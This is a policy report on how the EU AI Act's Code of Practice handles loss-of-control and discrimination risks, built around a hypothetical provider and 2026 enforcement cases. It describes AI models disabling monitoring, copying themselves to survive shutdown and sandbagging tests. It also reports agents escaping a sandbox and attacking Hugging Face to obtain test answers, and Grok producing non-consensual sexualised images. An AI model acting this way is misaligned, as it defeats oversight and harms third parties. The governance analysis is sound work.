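Norda starts by writing a scenario for each risk. In one, a customer lets the model maintain its servers. The model switches off a monitoring program, copies itself to a second server so that a restart won't interrupt its task, and keeps working after staff think they have stopped it. In the other, an update spreads the new bias to all 350 recruitment tools, and nobody notices for a year because each employer sees only its own applicants. METR's template has about ten sample scenarios on loss of control, such as a model that deliberately does badly in tests to hide what it can do. It has none on discrimination, so Norda would have to write its own.

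For both risks, Norda also has to gather information from outside its own tests. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as incident databases, expert interviews and consultations with vulnerable groups. The tests should bring out the model's worst behaviour and limit the danger that it detects a test and behaves better than usual. This danger is greatest for loss of control, where the behaviour being tested for may include hiding things from humans.

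Public tests for discrimination are more developed than those for loss of control. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities. BBQ, a test for social bias, supplied 58,492 of the questions. No question in the six benchmarks dealt with evading oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

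This result exaggerates the gap, because most of the six tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, and more specialised tests already existed. METR's template, from the same month, lists several for loss of control, including RepliBench, which tests whether a model can copy itself. BBQ is also less useful to Norda than its size suggests. Its questions are in English and mostly about American stereotypes, so they can't show how a model ranks German applications.

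A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks under the four specified risks and used them to test 18 models. Companies' loss-of-control scores ranged from 25.2 for Mistral to 75.4 for Anthropic, where higher is safer. When the researchers counted only each model's worst response to each test item, overall scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Worst responses matter a lot for loss of control because a model that behaves well 999 times can still escape on the next attempt.

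A journalist who uses this index to compare models will find a grade for loss of control but no separate one for discrimination, because the index takes its categories from the Code's compulsory list. Emmerson and colleagues describe the index as a summary of the available evidence, not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance.

Norda must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. Measure 3.4 allows numbers, words or a mixture, and one of its suggested formats is a risk matrix. These are Norda's invented estimates for loss of control in the first year after release, if it fixes nothing:

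| Outcome | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The model switches off monitoring at a customer, and staff notice within a day | 80–99% | Under €1 million |
| The model runs on outside computers for weeks before anyone can remove it | 0.1–5% | €50 million to €5 billion |
| Humans permanently lose control of the model | "Very unlikely" | Extreme |

And these are its invented estimates for discrimination:

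| Outcome | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters follow the model's ranking about a third of the time | 60–80% | About 40,000 applications a year wrongly left off shortlists |
| Recruiters almost always follow the ranking | 20–40% | About 120,000 applications a year |
| Other leading models disfavour the same group, whose members struggle to find work in whole occupations | 1–20% | Hundreds of thousands of applications a year; lasting inequality |

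The 120,000 is six percent of 2 million applications. All of the evidence needed here exists or could be collected. Norda has measured the gap, and the toolmakers can count the applications. Employers know how often recruiters overrule the ranking, though Norda doesn't. The last row would require someone to test several companies' models and compare the results with employment records.

For loss of control, Norda has good evidence only for the first row. The escapes of other companies' agents in the summer of 2026 are weak evidence of how often Norda's model would escape, so the range in the second row is wide. There are no past cases for the third row, so any number would be a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes harms that general-purpose AI already causes from risks that "have not yet materialised".

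### Deciding how much risk to accept

The second difference between the routes is in Measure 4.1. For each specified risk, a provider must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A model reaches Norda's first tier for loss of control when it can disable its own monitoring. It reaches the second when it can copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there for a week. The new model has reached the first tier but not the second.

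METR's template has a tier for models that could sabotage critical work inside an AI company, for instance by secretly making their successors misaligned. Another tier is for models that succeed at least half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more. The best models have probably passed that level since METR wrote the template in August 2025, and a company whose model has passed it would have to add a higher tier.

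For discrimination, Norda may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers aren't suitable. Tiers are a poor fit here because they have to be defined in terms of capabilities, and bias is a propensity. Norda therefore limits the gap between groups to one percentage point in each of the EU's 24 official languages. This limit is more precise than many capability tiers, but Norda could have chosen a much vaguer criterion, because only tiers have to be measurable. A criterion like "no more biased than comparable models" might be acceptable if Norda could justify it.

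Two other duties apply only to risks with tiers. For loss of control, Norda has to describe in advance which safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It does not have to give the AI Office such a plan or estimate for discrimination.

Difficulty of measurement doesn't fully explain why the exception covers some risks and not others, because the exception is unavailable for all four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank for companies to fill in, which suggests that the tier is hard to define, yet every signatory has to define one.

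ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also objects to letting companies decide what is acceptable, and says providers should at least explain what public benefit justifies releasing a model despite the risk. Its claim that all systemic risks are unacceptable would, taken literally, stop almost every release, because no provider can prove that a risk is zero. CSET points out that companies have to set their criteria in advance, so they can't simply relax them when a release is near. They can still amend the Framework, but they must record how and why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

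### Safeguards, reports and outside tests

Under Measure 4.2, Norda may proceed only if each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable, so once discrimination is on the list of identified risks, it can block a release just as loss of control can. Norda postpones the release because its six-point gap is far above its limit and its first tier for loss of control requires safeguards that Norda hasn't yet put in place.

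Norda trains the model to leave monitoring programs alone, limits its permissions and moves the monitoring to a computer the model can't reach. In another 2,000 runs, the model never tries to switch it off. But the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if customers start a million runs a day, there would be about 1,500 attempts a day. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty.

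Further training also reduces the hiring gap, but only to 1.5 points, still above Norda's limit. The company can keep trying to reduce the gap or restrict how customers use the model. It decides to release the model under a licence that forbids using it for recruitment until the gap is below one point. It then has to repeat the assessment, including whether 350 toolmakers will obey the licence.

Most of Samwald and colleagues' example safeguards suit misuse or loss of control better than bias. They include vetting users, filtering requests and making a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Cleaning the training data and retraining can help with both risks. Norda could also give toolmakers its test applications, since the examples include tools that help other companies reduce risk. The separate security commitment helps prevent people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself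 out of the company, but it doesn't address discrimination against applicants.

Norda explains all this in a Model Report, which it normally has to give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers Norda to be acting in good faith, Norda can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the full report, Norda must justify treating each risk as acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which the risk would no longer be acceptable. It must also compare the risks with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, Norda generally has to update the report every six months.

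The public sees much less. Norda must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. A toolmaker might therefore never see the detailed results for German applications.

Norda also has to let independent outside evaluators test the model for both risks. It may go without them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

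The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. A model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Norda's new model was more biased than its predecessor, so it wouldn't qualify on discrimination, at least before the fixes. A later model that was no more biased than an old one might qualify and so avoid outside tests for bias.

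ALLAI objects that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. This is especially true of bias, because a model built into 350 recruitment tools can do far more damage than an equally biased model built into ten. Norda could use the exception only if it foresaw no materially different scenario, and growth from ten tools to 350 ought to count as one. The rule also requires the new model to score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, but on many bias tests a higher score means a fairer model.

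### Serious incidents after release

Once the model is on the market, Norda has to monitor it and report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on what happened, counted from when Norda learns of its model's involvement:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
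| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Norda would have to report an incident if it suspected that its model was reasonably likely to be responsible, even without proof. If the model escaped from Norda's computers, the company would have to report it within five days, even if the escape hurt nobody. It would have 15 days to report an unlawful rejection caused by the hiring bias.

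The reporting duty also applies to risks that a provider has dropped from its assessment. If Norda had decided before release that discrimination wasn't a systemic risk, it would still have to report the unlawful rejection and consider it the next time it identified risks, so a rights risk can return to the assessment after release.

But Norda has to hear about the rejection first. An escape may leave traces in computer logs, while hiring bias may show up only in statistics on thousands of applicants, which no single employer has. Norda must look for incidents in media reports, research and incident databases, and make it easier for toolmakers and users to report them.

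The Commission has published a form for these reports. The form follows the Code's list of required information, which includes the harm, the people affected and the chain of events, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to report.

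The guidance on what counts as a rights incident is more limited. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), its draft guidance on serious incidents, covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes model providers' reporting duty. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a rights incident for high-risk systems. Discriminatory hiring is similar enough that Norda should probably report it too.

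Norda has to send its final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Resolving it means rectifying the harm if possible, and assessing and reducing the related systemic risks. If the model escaped, Norda would have to find and delete every copy. It could retrain a model that had caused discriminatory rejections, but it probably wouldn't know who the applicants were, and only the employers could reconsider them.

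## What companies and regulators have done with the category

According to the European Commission's list, 21 companies have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Several of the smaller signatories probably have no model in the top tier, so the safety chapter requires nothing of them for now.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter. It has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all. In July 2025 its chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list either.

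A company that doesn't sign the Code still has all the duties in the Act. The main difference is how the AI Office checks compliance. The Office can compare a signatory's conduct with the Code's numbered measures, whereas Meta, which didn't sign, has to explain and defend its own method. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information.

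### What the companies' own frameworks cover

Signatories send their Frameworks to the AI Office and usually don't have to publish them in full. Outsiders therefore learn most from the safety policies that companies publish voluntarily. Companies revise these policies often, and the table shows what they covered in 2025, when the Code was new.

| Policy | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Risks to rights |
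|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Tracks biological and chemical risks; studies the other two | Tracked | Tracks AI self-improvement; studies self-replication and evasion of safeguards | Dropped from the framework | No category |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Capability thresholds | Under study, no threshold | Thresholds for automated AI research | No threshold | No category |
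| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Limit on answers to dangerous questions | Covered as malicious use | Limit on lying in an honesty test | No limit | No category |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Capability threshold | Capability threshold | Thresholds for automated AI research; early work on models that undermine human control | Capability threshold | No category |

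Mistral was missing from METR's 2025 collection of published safety policies, which covered 12 companies.

The limits behind these entries differ greatly in strictness. xAI's limit for loss of control was a lying rate below 50% on a standard honesty test, which is generous and only loosely related to whether humans can switch the model off.

The Code required more on manipulation than most companies were doing. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, three months before the Code made it compulsory to cover manipulation, and planned to handle persuasion through its usage rules instead. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation two months after the Code came out.

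The criteria in OpenAI's framework also explain why discrimination is missing. OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bias in hiring is plausible and measurable, but it would not be severe enough and probably not new enough. The novelty condition closely resembles the narrow reading of "specific to" in the AI Act, although OpenAI wrote it for its own purposes.

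OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias and have published results on BBQ, a social-bias test, in their reports on new models. But their frameworks don't specify a level of bias that would stop a release. If a model scores slightly worse than its predecessor, readers can't tell whether the company would have delayed the launch because of it.

### The taskforce, the powers and the staff

The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the taskforce's third meeting, where one topic was how to forecast when models will reach more dangerous capabilities, perhaps by combining several companies' estimates into one for the whole industry. If one company expects a capability in six months and two others expect it in 18, the AI Office has a reason to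 ask why the first company expects it sooner.

The meeting also covered which manipulation scenarios companies should test, for example in chatbots or in AI-generated content that reaches many people. Manipulation is the compulsory risk closest to the concerns of rights organisations, so the meeting partly addressed those concerns too. Discrimination fits poorly into the forecasting work because the Code requires forecasts only for the four specified risks, and discrimination is not one of them.

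Until August 2026 the AI Office could ask providers for information but not compel them to answer. It can now fine a company for refusing an information request, as Stan notes, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page says it covers matters such as how a provider gives evaluators access to a model, how the Commission selects outside experts, and how a company can see the file and reply to preliminary findings before being fined.

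The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whom the European Commission named at the same time.

### What the August requests asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that companies with top-tier models received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties.

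Henna Virkkunen described the contents two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and buildings to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

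Nothing in this account concerns discrimination or privacy. The questions on outside evaluators and monitoring could bring up rights harms, since a company that monitors how customers use its model may notice a biased recruitment tool. But those questions apply to any risk, whereas the question about an AI stealing a model clearly comes from worries about loss of control. Copyright is strictly speaking a fundamental right too, because the Charter protects intellectual property, but the Act covers it in a separate part that applies to every GPAI provider.

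### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attackers were its own agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. No human seems to have told them to do this.

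The case falls under two of the Code's specified risks. Finding an unknown flaw and using it against a real company is cyber offence, and leaving a sandbox against the developer's wishes is at least a temporary loss of control. Nobody died, and the damage was limited.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It isn't clear whether OpenAI's report reached the Office before or after the post. If OpenAI realised on 16 July that its agents were responsible, the Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach ended on 21 July, the day of the post.

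The Office could do little in July except rely on OpenAI's cooperation, because its powers began on 2 August. On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but DLA Piper (2025) points out that much of the definition of a serious incident is vague. The definition also doesn't mention cyberattacks. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company that hasn't signed it could argue that an attack that did little damage isn't a serious incident.

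Rights law might fill this gap, because a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights is reportable. If escaped agents opened files containing users' personal data, the incident could breach data-protection rules, which would make the failure of control reportable as harm to rights.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's later conduct supports the second point. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws there. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a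 pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also hadn't reported that its agents had turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, which seems likely. The RubyGems episode may have been minor, but OpenAI made that judgement itself, and the public learned of the episode from outsiders.

US law would have helped less. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which use the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, at least an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the incident also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A company would need to investigate thoroughly before it knew whether it had to report. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest that the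 US may get information from the AI Office instead, because the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Anthropic had a similar incident in the summer, when a Claude model being tested reached the internet and got into the systems of three outside organisations. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed an update to cover such cases.

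The companies have a simple argument: both incidents happened during internal testing, and the Act exempts internal testing.

The Commission has at least three possible replies. The first is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's servers is operating in the real world. This reply is fairly weak, because the Act describes real-world testing as something a company plans, and nobody planned these attacks. The second applies only to OpenAI. The exemption is for models that aren't yet on the market, so it may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if EU customers could already use it in July. The unreleased model could still be exempt.

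The third reply is better. Article 55 requires providers of top-tier models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The mention of development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic both had top-tier models on the EU market, so the Commission could argue that they already had these duties and failed to assess the danger of their own tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter described roughly this theory to Bloomberg. The companies can answer that the duty applies to each model separately and doesn't cover a model that never reaches the market, and no court has decided the point.

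The answer matters a great deal for loss of control and much less for discrimination, because a model can escape before its developer sells it but cannot lead to discrimination against job applicants until an employer uses it.

### From questions to formal investigations

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was looking into the two companies.

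On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how far humans can still monitor what models do, and models that improve themselves. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page reports no results from the meeting. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

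The question about effects in the EU has a legal purpose, because a risk must have a significant impact on the Union market to count as systemic. Hugging Face is based in New York but has French founders and a Paris office.

According to Stanciuc, by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. After four months of enforcement, the AI Office had asked many questions but had not publicly found anyone in breach.

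Some organisations that had defended both kinds of concern in 2025 now wrote mainly about loss of control. The Future Society and Pour Demain had signed the civil society letter demanding compulsory assessment of rights risks. In November 2026 they joined CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, in a letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories asked the Commission to move beyond information requests to evaluations, withdrawals from the market and fines where needed. They also wanted the EU to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results instead of accepting them.

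### Grok and the images of women and children

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

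The harm was to fundamental rights on a very large scale, including dignity, privacy and the rights of the child. xAI had signed the one chapter of the Code that names intimate images made without consent as an example of a risk to consider. But the investigation the Commission opened on 26 January 2026 was under the Digital Services Act, to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Ireland's data-protection authority opened an inquiry under the GDPR in February.

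Timing alone could explain why the Commission used the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. In January it could already fine a platform, but it had no power to fine a GPAI provider until August. The Digital Services Act was also easier to use. X is a very large platform, and the law lists both illegal content and gender-based violence as risks. Under the AI Act, xAI could have argued that people had used much weaker software to undress women in photographs since at least 2019, so the risk wasn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

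Grok's integration into X probably mattered more than its ability to edit images. Anyone could reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to edit her photograph, and her followers would see the result. Users of a separate undressing app would have had to upload the photograph, save the result and post it somewhere. Platform law therefore suits this case, but it doesn't cover the separate apps.

### Why lawmakers added a ban

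Lawmakers added the ninth banned practice to the AI Act in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 to deal with those apps, which the European Commission calls "nudification" apps.

The ban covers harms that the older rules miss. Suppose a small company builds an undressing app on a free image model and gets 200,000 users in the EU. The platform isn't very large, the model isn't in the top tier, and the Act's ordinary rules on deepfakes only require a label, which doesn't stop a fake nude from humiliating the person in it. The ban makes the app illegal regardless of how many users it has or how advanced its model is.

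Fines for banned practices are also higher, at up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover or €35 million, compared with 3% or €15 million for breaching the systemic-risk duties.

Under a ban, nobody has to decide how many such images are acceptable, either. Some questions of degree remain, because a general chatbot can draw thousands of harmless things and occasionally a harmful one. In its March 2026 position, Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective safeguards against these images, and somebody has to judge whether safeguards are effective. That judgement resembles the risk assessment a provider makes under the Code, except that the law now names the harm, so the company can't decide that it falls outside the category.

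The AI Office may also be the one to enforce the ban against a product like Grok. 高 writes that the Office's enforcement work now covers prohibited practices as well as GPAI providers. A future case of this kind could therefore fall under the AI Act's rules for banned uses.

### ChatGPT under both laws

ChatGPT didn't fit easily into the Digital Services Act. In 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata thought that a standalone service that generates its own text would in principle fall outside the law's categories of online services, though they saw chatbots becoming harder to distinguish from search engines. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a chatbot that writes an answer from web pages does the job of a search engine, even if it doesn't return a list of links.

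The Commission took that view on 31 August 2026. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and designated it as a very large search engine, because ChatGPT answers users' questions partly by searching the web. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* counts 28 designated services after the decision, which also covered Reddit and Roblox.

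OpenAI has to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks by January 2027, and the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists risks to fundamental rights among them. If ChatGPT recommended cheaper districts to flat-hunters with Turkish names, OpenAI would have to treat this as a possible systemic risk, even if every older model had done the same.

It is less certain how much of ChatGPT the duty covers, because many conversations involve no web search, such as when someone pastes in a cover letter and asks for improvements. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" of the search engine, and the law requires companies to assess those too. They add that even without this argument, OpenAI would have to examine the model, because its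 training and the way it chooses sources affect its search answers.

Unlike the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, the designation also lets vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and the company's countermeasures. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

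### What recital 118 does with the overlap

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, complying with the Digital Services Act is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties for models inside very large platforms and search engines, except for significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. This presumption was already in the 2023 drafts.

Three uses of one OpenAI model show how this could work:

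- ChatGPT gives biased answers to people searching for flats. The Digital Services Act covers this risk, so if OpenAI follows that law, it can argue that it needn't assess the same bias again for the AI Office.
- Another company uses the model in a recruitment tool. The model isn't part of ChatGPT there, so the presumption doesn't help OpenAI and only the AI Act's rules for models apply to it.
- Agents built on the model escape from a test. The Digital Services Act deals with risks from a service that people use, so this is a matter for the AI Act, if the research exemption allows it.

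The recital therefore tends to leave risks to fundamental rights to the Digital Services Act and loss of control to the AI Act. Weapons risks are harder to place because the Digital Services Act also covers public security, but an assessment of a search engine would probably not include expert tests of whether its model can help someone alter a virus.

The presumption is weak, partly because it appears only in a recital, and a court could hardly let a recital override Article 55. It also depends on actual compliance with the other law, which nobody can check for ChatGPT before 2027. It would have been of little use to xAI in January 2026, since the Commission suspected that X had not complied.

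### Where that leaves discrimination

No enforcement step reported by early December 2026 used the AI Act's systemic-risk rules against a harm to rights. Providers may be assessing discrimination in their reports to the AI Office, but those reports are confidential.

The visible work on rights is happening under other parts of the Act. In November the Commission published a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments, written with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to Uuk, certain organisations that use high-risk AI will have to complete it before they start using the system and report the results to their national authority. The template is meant for organisations such as a public employment service that uses a tool to rank candidates. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 and falls on the user of the tool, who usually can't see how the underlying model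 was trained.

Member states were due to name a single contact point for enforcement by August 2025, but 高 reports that only eight had notified the Commission by March 2026. A rights complaint about a high-risk tool may therefore reach an authority with little experience and few staff, while a complaint about a model escaping human control goes to a specialised office in Brussels.

Rights organisations still have ways to influence that office. In November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. She had co-written one of the sharpest criticisms of the Code's treatment of rights. The forum only gives advice. Its members were considering AI companions and AI agents as topics.

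The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The channel for companies may be the most useful for complaints about discrimination. The maker of a CV-ranking tool could test a model, find that it marks down people who write in dialect, and complain that the model's provider had never assessed the bias. To handle that complaint properly, the AI Office would have to take a position on whether the bias is a systemic risk.
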